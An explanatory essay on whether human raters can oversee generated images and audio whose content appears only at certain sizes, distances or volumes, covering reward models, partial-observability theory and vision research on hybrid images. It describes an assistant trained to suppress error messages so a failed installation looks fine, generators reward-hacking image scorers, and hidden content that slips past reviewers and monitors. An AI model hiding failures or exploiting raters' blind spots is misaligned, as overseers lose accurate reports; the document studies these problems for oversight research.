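# Can human raters oversee images and audio whose content depends on viewing conditions?

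## How people rate images and sound, and what viewing conditions are

Companies that build image and speech generators rely on people to judge whether outputs are good and whether they are permitted. These raters usually see or hear each item only once before judging it, often on their own equipment. That is enough for most outputs, since a picture of a dog shows a dog on both a phone and a large monitor. But some images and recordings have content that is noticeable only at a certain size, distance or volume, or only to some people, so a rater can approve one without having perceived all of it.

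At full size, a generated picture of a market street might show awnings, doorways, shoppers and the shadows between the stalls. When the picture is shrunk to a thumbnail or seen from across the room, the doorways and shadows join into large letters that spell BREAD. Even a careful rater could approve the picture at full size without noticing the word. The letters are only broad, soft differences between light and dark, and up close the sharp edges of the awnings and shoppers make them hard to see. From farther away, the eye can no longer make out those edges but can still see the letters.

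*Viewing conditions* are everything besides the file itself that affects how a person perceives an image or audio file: size, distance, screen, crop, playback equipment, volume, the time allowed, and the person's sight or hearing. A *view* is one presentation of an item under one set of viewing conditions, such as the market street shown as a thumbnail on a phone. *View-dependent content* is content that a person perceives in some views of an item but not in others, such as the word BREAD.

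*Spatial frequency* is how finely a pattern varies across an image. Researchers count it in cycles (one change from light to dark and back) per image or per degree of visual angle, the angle that the picture fills at the eye. The count per image is fixed by the file, but the count per degree also depends on how large the picture is displayed and how far away the viewer sits. Suppose the letters in a picture go from light to dark and back eight times across its width. If the picture is 15 centimetres wide and the viewer sits 60 centimetres away, it fills about 14 degrees, and the letters vary at about 0.6 cycles per degree. If the same picture is shrunk to a 2-centimetre thumbnail at the same distance, the letters vary at about 4 cycles per degree, which is about seven times finer. Hybrid images, which join the coarse structure of one picture to the fine detail of another, depend on this shift.

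### From a rating to a trained generator

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares model outputs to supply training or evaluation data. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure for rating generated images that later projects have broadly kept. They took 10,000 prompts from real users, each with four to nine images. A rater saw the prompt and one image at a time, scored the image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match with the text and fidelity, and ticked boxes for faults such as deformed bodies. The rater then saw all the images for that prompt together and dragged them into five slots, from best to worst. The rankings for the 8,878 usable prompts gave 136,892 pairs of a better and a worse image. Raters may well have seen each image at two sizes, because a screen with nine images probably shows each one smaller than a screen with one, but Xu and colleagues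 don't report the sizes.

The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a model trained on human ratings to predict them. It gives each image a score *s*, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a rater prefers one image to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an image that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) fits a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, to allow for raters who err or disagree. Both designs take the prompt and the image as inputs but not the rater's viewing distance, so the model cannot learn that a choice held only at one distance.

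The reward model then replaces the raters while the generator trains. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from noise and remove it over many steps. Xu and colleagues ran one to a random point between the thirtieth and the fortieth of its forty steps, estimated the finished image from there, scored the estimate with the reward model, and adjusted the generator's weights to raise the score. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had raters click on the places where an image looked wrong, as well as score images. A model trained to predict these clicks can pick out regions for the generator to repaint. The project's dataset is called RichHF-18K.

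People rate speech in much the same way, except that they can't compare two clips at a glance. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) required listeners to play two spoken replies to the end before replaying either. The second reply got slightly higher ratings, as it also did among people who read the replies one after the other. In 23% of the audio trials, listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second. In *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), people scored 20 versions of each spoken response on a five-point scale, and only pairs whose scores differed by more than three points were used to train the reward model and then the generator.

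The human evidence in this chain can be quite limited. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used 315 comparisons, each judged by three listeners, to steer a model that then labelled more than 10,000 others. For *UniSRM* (2026), a reward model for speech, a language model supplied preference labels and people checked them. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) collected judgments on seven aspects of generated images from one rater per pair, so the only human evidence about each pair is one person's view on one screen.

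### Checking an output against a rule

A *reviewer* instead decides whether an item breaks a rule. Usually a *monitor*, which is a classifier or general model, first checks outputs for content that the operator wants to block or send to a person. The monitor passes most items, blocks some, and queues doubtful ones for review. User complaints may also enter the queue. The reviewer opens an item, compares it with what the rule forbids, then allows it, removes it or hands it to a colleague.

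Overlooking something matters more in review than in rating. A rater who overlooks the hidden word BREAD in two market scenes can still judge correctly which picture is better, but a reviewer who overlooks it while applying a rule against hidden words gets the answer wrong. The queue adds another difficulty, because reviewers never open items that the monitor has passed unless somebody complains.

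In practice, datasets mix the two jobs. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, the same raters who rank images for beauty also check them against a short list of rules, using tick-boxes that include sexual content, violence and defamation of a group. The raters in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset on harm in generated images, are closer to reviewers. They saw 50 prompts with their images, one at a time, and each image stayed hidden until the rater pressed a button to show sensitive content. They then rated how harmful the image seemed to them and might seem to others.

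### What the datasets record about the view

Published accounts of preference data describe who the raters were and how well they agreed much more carefully than they describe the conditions for viewing or listening. The table compares five accounts: those of the three image datasets above, the speech experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, and *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic speech whose organisers asked 200 listeners to wear headphones in a quiet place.

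| Source | Device, display size, distance, zoom | Headphones | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (images) | None stated | Not applicable | Two months for the whole project; none per item |
| Liang and colleagues (images) | A web interface; nothing further | Not applicable | About 3,000 hours in total |
| Ma and colleagues (images) | None stated | Not applicable | Averages for two example pairs |
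| *TTSDS2* (speech) | Not applicable | Requested | Median session of 32 minutes |
| Broukhim and colleagues (speech) | Not applicable | None stated | Average of 136 seconds per audio trial |

The largest gap in information about viewing conditions is in the image datasets. Ma and colleagues mention image size only to tell raters to disregard it when choosing between two pictures. That instruction is sensible if the worry is that raters will favor a picture because it is bigger. But it also suggests that sizes differed, and the published account does not give them.

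The available rating times differ widely. For the two example pairs, Ma and colleagues give averages of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, with individual answers ranging from under a second to about 23 seconds. (Those examples are worded as a task of spotting synthetic images, so the task may have differed slightly from the usual one.) The supplement to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* reports a total of around 3,000 hours for 18,000 images with three raters each, or a little over three minutes per rater per image. A rater who spends three minutes on an image and has to click on each fault has time to lean back or zoom in, while one who takes six seconds probably does neither. This is an inference from averages, though, and neither project reports whether anyone zoomed.

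Adding raters does not obviously help. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained on the pairs where confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%. Suppose four of nineteen raters had looked at the market street on a phone, seen BREAD and voted against the image. Their votes would lower the agreement, and the filter could remove the pair from the training set, treating a difference in viewing conditions as rater error. If all nineteen had used similar monitors, they would have agreed and the pair would have stayed.

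Raters sometimes judge material meant to be seen at different distances. For *TASTE* (2026), designers compared generated posters, logos, social media posts and printed matter in one online evaluation environment. People see a poster from across a street and a logo at the size of a fingernail, so a comparison on a monitor may not match how they see either one.

Speech researchers pay more attention to playback. Besides the request in *TTSDS2*, the people who checked labels for *UniSRM* had to use headphones in a quiet room. But listeners can agree to such a request and then use a laptop's speaker, so a check would be more reliable. Broukhim and colleagues logged participants' behaviour, including replays, deliberation time and changes of mind. Their questionnaire asked about age, education, languages and time zone, but not about hearing. That omission could matter, since sensitivity to high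 tones declines with age and their participants ranged from 20 to 75. The 56 annotators for *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* (2025) were all between 23 and 31, so they may hear tones that many older customers cannot.

These conditions are not especially hard to record. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of preferences between written answers, blurred the text and let raters uncover it with the mouse, which produced a log of the words each person uncovered and for how long. An image interface could log display size, zoom and time on screen more easily.

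### Laboratory standards and an online substitute

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, has long published recommendations for tests in which people judge picture or speech quality. Recommendation BT.500, for television pictures, covers the brightness of the screen and the background behind it, and bases viewing distance on picture height. It also calls for organisers to test observers' visual acuity and colour vision. For a picture of 1,080 lines, the usual distance is about three picture heights, at which one pixel spans roughly a sixtieth of a degree of the viewer's field of view. Recommendation P.800, for telephone speech, limits room noise and sets the sound level at the ear. Recommendation P.808 adapts speech tests to paid online listeners and adds checks on their headphones and surroundings.

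These standards make results repeatable, but they do not make a test sensitive to view-dependent content and could even make it less sensitive. If BREAD becomes legible only at ten picture heights, a laboratory that seats every observer at three will miss it every time, even though its observers agree closely. An uncontrolled crowd of raters on phones, tablets and monitors might cover more views by accident, but nobody can tell afterwards which rater had which view. A study of view-dependent content should borrow mainly the ITU practice of measuring and reporting conditions, and then vary those conditions on purpose.

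For raters at home, distance looks like the hardest condition to measure. Qisheng Li, Sung Jun Joo, Jason Yeatman and Katharina Reinecke offered a solution in 2020, in a paper on what they call the virtual chinrest, after the support that holds a participant's head still in a vision laboratory. The participant first holds a bank card against the screen and resizes a picture of a card until the two match. Bank cards have a standard size, so this gives the number of pixels per centimetre. The participant then closes one eye and stares at a fixed mark while a dot drifts sideways, and presses a key when the dot vanishes. It vanishes because it has entered the blind spot, the patch of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which lies at a fairly constant angle of about 13.5 degrees from the centre of gaze. Simple trigonometry does the rest:

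viewing distance = distance from mark to dot / tan(13.5°)

If the dot disappears 12 centimetres from the mark, the viewer is estimated to be about 50 centimetres from the screen. In laboratory checks, the average error was 3.25 centimetres. That is too imprecise for some fine measurements of eyesight, but easily accurate enough to tell a person at a desk from a person across the room. The estimate stops being accurate when the participant leans back or picks up the phone, so a long rating session would need several measurements.

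### Three ways to miss something

Knowing the distance would settle only part of the matter, because a person can miss content for quite different reasons.

A rater's viewing conditions may make the content impossible to perceive. A phone's small speaker doesn't reproduce a low hum, and a line of tiny print disappears when the interface shrinks the image. Raters can then perceive the content only under different conditions, however much care or time they take.

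Raters can also fail to notice content that is perceptible. They attend to some parts of an image before others. The raters in Liang and colleagues' study marked faces and hands more often than necessary, and the researchers had to keep telling them to be less fussy about them. Broukhim and colleagues describe a case in audio, where one of two replies to a request for a six-month wrestling storyline crowned its champion after three months and then broke off. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it even though every word was audible. The researchers suggest that the structure of a story is harder to check across 72 seconds of narration than on a page. In cases like these, a hint or a specific question might be enough to make raters notice the content.

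Finally, the rater may notice the content but not understand it. The letters may be clear but in a script the rater cannot read, or the phrase may be slang from another country. Xu and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with prompts, so they told raters to look up unfamiliar words and let them score the image as a whole if part of the prompt was still unclear.

A simple way to separate these cases is to tell the rater exactly what to look or listen for, without changing the view. If they still cannot find it, the view is the problem. If they find it at once, they had failed to notice it. If they can copy out the letters but cannot explain them, they lack knowledge. Ordinary rating forms cannot make these distinctions, because the rater may tick "no problem" in all three cases. The form in *Whose View of Safety?* goes further than most by including options for raters who could not make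 sense of an image or who lacked the cultural context. Those options help only raters who know they have missed something, and a rater who has not seen the word BREAD in the image has no reason to choose either.

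## Theory: what training rewards when raters see one view

A rater who misses the word BREAD scores the image as an ordinary market street. One such score does little harm, but training on thousands of them may change the generator. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what to expect under *partial observability*, where a rater judges an output after seeing only part of what matters about it. The paper is about software assistants, but its argument also applies to images with a few changes.

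### True value and apparent value

The argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a system against a reward model. Researchers call the system in training a *policy*, written π. Each run of the policy produces a sequence of states, s, which includes everything that happened, and G(s) is what that run is really worth to the rater. The rater sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. Their belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability they give to each possible run s′ after seeing observation o. To the rater, then, the run appears to be worth

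G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible run s′

This is the average true value of all the runs that might lie behind the observation, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Averaging over the runs that a policy actually produces gives two ways to evaluate it:

J(π) = average of G(s), the true objective

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s), the observed objective

Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs, provided that comparisons are unlimited and each run always produces the same observation. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, which depend only on how the runs look to them.

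In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then a second package, CUDA. It can switch off error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried it. If the rater thinks a silent failure is unlikely, switching off the messages gets the best ratings, and the assistant learns to do this in training. In simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicted.

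### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's *overestimation error* is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. Its *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the respective averages of these errors over the runs of a policy π.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that the rater overestimates it more and it looks better. "Deceptive" here means that training systematically produces false beliefs, without implying intent. A policy shows *overjustification* relative to the reference policy if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, meaning that the rater underestimates it less but it performs worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through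 last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Let π* be a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and let π_obs be one that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. By the paper's main theorem, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, so for any policy E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J. Applying this to both policies and rearranging gives

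[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

Each policy scores higher than the other on its own objective, so both brackets on the right are positive, and at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the bracket with E⁺ is positive, and overjustification if the bracket with E⁻ is positive.

This result follows mostly from the definitions, so it holds very generally. It does not show how often the two objectives favour different policies, or whether real training gets close to the optimum. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result in terms of the size of the errors. A worse policy can look best only if the errors in its favour are at least as large as its loss in true value.

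In the theorem, the rater's belief can be any set of probabilities, however unreasonable, but it must stay the same whichever policy produced the output. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would make J_obs equal to J, even without seeing anything, because they could work out the policy's average value directly. The model also assumes a single rater with fixed values, who chooses somewhat randomly but tends to pick the option with the higher expected value. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

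### The rater's view as the observation

For an image, the "state" is the file together with how it appears in every view, and its true value is its average value across the views users will have. The observation is what the rater perceives in one view. The belief is what the rater assumes about the other views, probably without thinking about it.

In an invented example with three images, 60% of users see thumbnails and the rest see the images close up. Image B is worth 0.80 to users who see it close up and −1 to those who see the thumbnail, so its true value, averaged over all users, is 0.4 × 0.80 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.28. Image C looks identical to B close up, but its thumbnail has no problem.

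| Image | Value close up | Value as a thumbnail | True value | Apparent value to a trusting close-up rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | −1 | −0.28 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the generator can produce only A or B, and every rater looks close up and trusts what they see, training selects B, and the result is deceptive inflation. The observed objective rises by 0.10 and the true one falls by 0.98, so the overestimation error rises by the sum of the two, 1.08, as the proof requires.

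A suspicious rater would do better here. If they think a picture like B has a probability p of failing as a thumbnail, they expect it to be worth 0.80 − 1.08p, and they prefer A once p passes about 9%. But C looks the same as B, so they are equally suspicious of it. If the generator can produce A or C, training now selects A, although C is better for every user. The generator learns to avoid detailed pictures because raters can't check them, which is called overjustification. No value of p leads the rater to choose correctly both between A and B and between A and C. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which training doesn't reach the best policy, however the rater chooses.

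The translation's one weak point is that raters may use their own phones and monitors. The same file then produces different observations, and the proof that RLHF maximises J_obs no longer works. The reward model learns from a mixture of choices made in different views, which does not generally determine the average of the values behind those choices. What the model learns depends on how the ratings are combined.

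### Combining ratings from different views

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this kind of mixture. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model. Their main example is a rater's income, but the rater's view also fits the definition.

Suppose that a share q of the ratings of A and B comes from people who see thumbnails. If raters give scores and the reward model learns to predict the average, B's score is

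0.80(1 − q) − q = 0.80 − 1.80q

B's average score falls below A's 0.70 once q, the share of raters who see thumbnails, passes about 5.6%. If raters instead choose between the two images, those who see them close up pick B and those who see thumbnails pick A, so most raters pick A only once q passes 50%. With q at 20%, the same raters would therefore steer the generator away from B if they gave scores, but towards it if they chose between the images. A choice records which image a rater preferred but not by how much, so B's lead of 0.10 close up counts as much as its deficit of 1.70 as a thumbnail.

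This matters in practice because developers commonly train on rankings and keep any scores they collect as extra information (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Real raters are less consistent than this, which helps. Their choices vary more when the difference in value is small, so those choices contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each rater's choices with the same formula that reward models use, but multiply the difference in value by a factor β, which is higher for more consistent raters. With β at 1, close-up raters pick B about 52% of the time and thumbnail raters about 15% of the time, and the overall vote turns against B once q passes 6.7%. With β at 10, that threshold is about 32%, and it approaches 50% as β grows further. Gölz and colleagues also prove that when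 β is large and each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee more than roughly 2/β of the best achievable average value.

Whether the reward model learns to avoid B can also depend on which other images are in the comparison set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to choices ranks items by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an item wins against the others. With only A and B, this is the same as majority choice. Adding seven images worth 0.60 in every view makes nine, the largest set in Xu and colleagues' data. A thumbnail rater places B below all eight others, so B loses eight comparisons instead of one. If raters are consistent and compare every pair equally often, B falls below A once q passes one in nine, or about 11%. If the seven extra images were instead all worse than −1, B would beat them in both views and the threshold would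 stay at 50%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the average values can't always be recovered from choices alone, however many are collected. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion about trade-offs between prompts, where fixing a dangerous medical error and polishing a sentence each count as one win. To address this, they asked five people how much they would pay for the better of two answers. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and the raters reported that each took only about 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice.

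If the lowest score on the form corresponds to 0, thumbnail raters cannot express −1, and the threshold rises from 5.6% to 12.5%. Average scores can also give the right ranking but be far from the true values. At q = 10%, B's average score is 0.62, but its true value is −0.28. If the project records each rater's view, it can correct this error by weighting the ratings so that thumbnails count for 60%, as they do among users. If nobody rates thumbnails, though, the project cannot detect the problem with B from either scores or choices.

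Even if nobody recorded which raters saw thumbnails, the reward model can still learn that ratings of B vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a range of values for each output, much as Ma and colleagues' model predicts a spread, and training can then aim to raise the low end of the range. They tested this on language-model data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best version of their method did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. An image project could use the method too, but might also penalise pictures that raters disagree about only as a matter of taste.

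### Unpunished content and rewarded content

In the example, training favours B over A because B looks slightly better close up, not because of B's flaw. C has no flaw and looks as good as B close up, so close-up raters give B and C the same score, and their ratings don't push the generator from one to the other.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before this training, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. At the optimum, the odds between two outputs are their original odds multiplied by e^(difference in score / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the generator starts by producing A 50% of the time, C 49.5% and B 0.5%. With λ at 0.05, B's share rises to about 0.9% and C's to about 87%, but there are still 99 copies of C for every B because the two get the same score. Training does not penalize the flaw, and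 B becomes more common only because training favors the whole group of pictures that look like it.

The theorem of Lang and colleagues does not cover a choice between B and C alone, because a generator that always produces C is optimal for both objectives. Real training may still drift towards B by accident, but the theory gives no reason to expect this more than a drift towards C.

Training favours hidden content that also raises the visible score. Raters might like the stronger contrast that the letters give the market street without noticing the word. Training would then favour pictures with letters over similar pictures without them. It could also favour pictures with a hidden flaw if avoiding the flaw made them look worse close up. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that a system puts too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates,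 assuming that all qualities compete for limited effort. An image generator might have to trade fine detail against a clear thumbnail, or one good composition might serve both. Because the proof assumes this competition, only experiments can establish whether it exists for images.

There is decent evidence that raters' scores can diverge from true quality, but it comes mostly from outside image generation. In an early robotics case, people rewarded a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. For language models, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a result from Wen and colleagues (2024) in which human evaluators' ratings of performance rose by 9.4 points after training while the true score fell by 1.8. Neither result shows that hidden letters make an image more attractive. A direct test would have people rate, at one size, pairs of images that differ only in whether they contain the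 hidden content.

Training can also favor hidden content if the reward model responds to it, even though the raters did not. The reward model receives the pixels rather than the rater's perception of them, and it may have learned patterns that have little to do with what people like. In a related case, the image-translation network CycleGAN encoded information in faint texture because a second network had to reconstruct the original picture from its output.

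Reward models for images do depart from human judgment. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with obvious faults. HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs, which is close to chance. Another model, Aesthetic Score, did so in 84. The researchers also trained versions of a generator with HPS, with two rewards for matching the prompt, and with a combination. Every version produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and misshapen tennis rackets.

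More human data does not remove the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward model to about 5 million human votes. As a generator trained on that reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The generator made images 512 pixels wide during training and 1,024 pixels wide in use, so the reward model scored a different size from the one people saw. The experiments did not isolate the effect of this difference.

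People could see the faults described in both studies at normal size. So the studies show that a generator can exploit a reward model's errors, but not that reward models favour content that people see only in other views. Researchers could check this by comparing a reward model's scores on the same matched pairs.

### Proposed remedies

Lang and colleagues suggest telling the learning system what the rater believes. The reward model would then treat a high rating as praise for what the rater thought had happened, rather than for what did. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. This version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values, if the feedback is consistent with only one answer.

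Often it does not. Even a developer who knew exactly how suspicious the close-up raters were could recover only a weighted average of B and C, because every rating of one is also a rating of the other.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the idea more realistic by assuming the rater has beliefs about a few features of an output, such as whether it contains text, instead of about every possible state. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Since nobody has a full list of the features people care about, Lang and Forré propose building the belief model from the internal representations of large AI models. This proposal has no experimental support yet.

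Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models do not transfer to open-ended tasks. They train a monitor to look for deception in the full record of what a system did. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the system for each one it confirms. They prove that this removes the incentive to deceive if the penalty outweighs the gain from deceiving and the verifier's errors are small enough. The method worked better than earlier ones on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With images, the monitor would have the complete file but would still have to examine it in a view where the content appears.

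The simplest remedy is to show raters more before they judge. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before rating it. Models trained on these ratings were more useful than models trained on immediate reactions, both in simulations and in experiments with people. The equivalent for images is to show a thumbnail next to the full-size picture, which adds almost no work. A rater who saw both sizes could tell B from C, which no model of a close-up rater's beliefs can do, although any fixed list of views will leave some out.

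## Vision experiments: what people can see and what they notice

A thumbnail helps a rater only if the hidden content is visible at that size and the rater then notices it. Vision scientists have studied both steps for decades, mostly with students, radiologists and airport screeners rather than people who rate AI outputs.

### How fine a pattern the eye can see

To see a pattern, a person needs enough *contrast* between its light and dark parts. For a pattern of stripes, researchers define this as

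contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the brightness of the lightest and darkest points. Pure black and white stripes have a contrast of 1, or 100%. An experimenter fades the stripes until the viewer can only just detect them, and *contrast sensitivity* is 1 divided by the contrast at that point. Someone who can just detect stripes with 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100.

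Sensitivity is highest at roughly 4 to 20 cycles per degree, according to *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* (Brady and Oliva, 2012), and many other measurements place the peak near the bottom of that range. Sensitivity falls gradually for coarser patterns and steeply for finer ones. Standard 20/20 vision corresponds to about 30 cycles per degree, and hardly anyone can see stripes finer than about 60, even in pure black and white.

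Suppose a picture contains a broad shape of 8 cycles per image and a fine texture of 128, and the viewer sits 60 centimetres away. The angle that the picture fills is

visual angle = 2 · arctan(width / (2 · distance))

and dividing the cycles per image by this angle gives the cycles per degree.

| Displayed width | Visual angle | Broad shape | Fine texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 cm | 12.8° | 0.6 cycles per degree | 10 cycles per degree |
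| 1.5 cm | 1.4° | 5.6 cycles per degree | 89 cycles per degree |

At full size, the eye is very sensitive to the texture and less so to the shape. In the thumbnail, the eye's sensitivity to the shape is near its peak, and the texture is too fine to see. Standing 5.4 metres from the full-size picture would have the same effect, because the picture would fill 1.4 degrees of the visual field, as the thumbnail does. Many screens could not show the texture in the thumbnail anyway, because drawing 128 cycles takes at least 256 pixels, and 1.5 centimetres of an ordinary desktop monitor has fewer than 60.

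This explains why the word BREAD is so clear in a thumbnail of the market street, but not why a rater misses it at full size. People easily see strong patterns at 0.6 cycles per degree, such as the shadows of railings on a pavement. The finer detail around the letters hides them, an effect called *masking*.

### Hybrid images

To study masking, researchers build pictures whose coarse and fine structure conflict. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, give a recipe. They blur one picture so that only its coarse structure remains, remove the coarse structure from another, and add the results:

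H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the two pictures, expressed as amounts of each spatial frequency. G₁ and G₂ are filters that keep coarse frequencies and fade out fine ones, so 1 − G₂ keeps the fine ones. Each filter has a cut-off, the frequency whose strength it halves, and the illusion works best when there is a gap between the two cut-offs. In one example, the coarse structure comes from a picture of an angry man and the detail from a picture of a stern woman. When the filters overlap little, people see the woman up close and the man from a few metres away. With more overlap, the face looks ambiguous up close.

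Brady and Oliva calculated how much of each picture in a hybrid image is available to the eye at different distances. They found that the coarse picture is available at almost every distance, including up close, while the fine one is available only at some. When both are available, viewers take the coarse blobs for shadows or noise, or group them with nearby sharp edges. The coarse picture is easier to hide if the two pictures line up. Oliva and colleagues hid a cheetah's face behind a tiger's by matching the positions of the heads, eyes and mouths. They found symmetrical or repetitive coarse patterns harder to hide, so a rater looking from close up probably has a better chance of spotting a hidden chequerboard than an irregular word.

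Coarse patterns can also mask fine ones. Oliva and colleagues placed fine letters over a coarse texture that resembled writing, to make text that only a nearby reader could make out. It was legible from less than a metre away but not from about two metres. Without the texture, the same letters were easy to read from much farther away, so acuity alone did not set the limit. These are demonstrations for readers to try, not measurements of a group of viewers, and the distances depend on the size of the text.

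The design drew on an earlier finding that noise hides letters best at about 3 cycles per letter. As a rough guide, a five-letter word that spans a picture needs about 15 cycles per image. That is 1.2 cycles per degree in the full-size picture above and about 10 in the thumbnail, a frequency to which the eye is sensitive. A line of 30 letters needs about 90 cycles per image, or 63 cycles per degree in the thumbnail, which is too fine to read. A thumbnail that exposes BREAD could still hide a sentence, so a reviewer would also need to try an intermediate size.

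### Time, task and movement

Viewing time, as well as distance, affects which picture people see. In 1994, Schyns and Oliva flashed hybrid images that combined the coarse detail of one scene (spatial frequencies below 8 cycles per image) with the fine detail of another (above 24). As Oliva and colleagues recount, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse scene, while those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. They did not realise that the image had two interpretations.

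Schyns and Oliva (1999), in *Dr. Angry and Mr. Smile*, varied the question they asked people about hybrid faces. Their *Perceptual Scale Information For Face Categorizations* describes each hybrid as a coarse face combined with a fine face of the opposite sex and a different expression. Michael Bach's online demonstration, also titled *Dr. Angry and Mr. Smile*, gives the coarse face as below 2 cycles per degree and the fine one as above 8. Each hybrid appeared for 50 milliseconds. People tended to answer from the coarse face when asked whether the face was happy, angry or neutral. When asked whether it was a man's or a woman's, they used the coarse and fine faces about equally often. They did not report noticing two expressions or two sexes.

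So the question alone can determine which part of an image a person uses. A rating form that asks about deformed hands may direct attention to fine detail, and one that asks about composition may favour coarse structure. However, the participants in these experiments were not rating images, and they saw each image for only a twentieth of a second, a limit that rating forms do not impose.

In Brady and Oliva's first experiment, eight observers took as long as they liked to judge 18 hybrid faces, each 10.9 centimetres tall. Each hybrid combined a neutral and an emotional expression of the same person, and both originals appeared beside it. In the static condition, observers stood at one of twelve distances from half a metre to six metres and said which original the hybrid resembled more. In the moving condition, they walked towards or away from the screen and stopped when the hybrid looked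 equally like both.

Observers who walked towards the screen stopped about where their static answers predicted. The 11-centimetre difference is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Those who walked away went about 107 centimetres past the predicted point. At the distance where they reported an even split, they had chosen the fine face in only 23% of static trials. They kept reporting details that they could no longer see, or could barely see.

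The lag also appeared when 18 other observers stayed seated while the pictures grew or shrank on a monitor. As the pictures shrank, the lag was equivalent to 109 centimetres. A third group of 14 walked towards and away from hybrids of scenes such as bedrooms and forests, and the lag when walking away was 54 centimetres. Brady and Oliva argue that the lag is sensible, because an animal that looked like a tiger up close is still more likely to be a tiger than a dog once it has moved far enough away for its stripes to blur.

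A reviewer who opens an image at full size and then zooms out to check for hidden content may miss it, because a market street can keep looking like a market street even after the hidden letters become visible. Showing the thumbnail first should prevent this. This is an extrapolation, since the observers were comparing two pictures they already knew, while a reviewer usually knows only one.

### Looking without noticing

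People can also miss something unmasked and fully visible if they don't expect it and are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known experiment, people watched a video and counted a basketball team's passes. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

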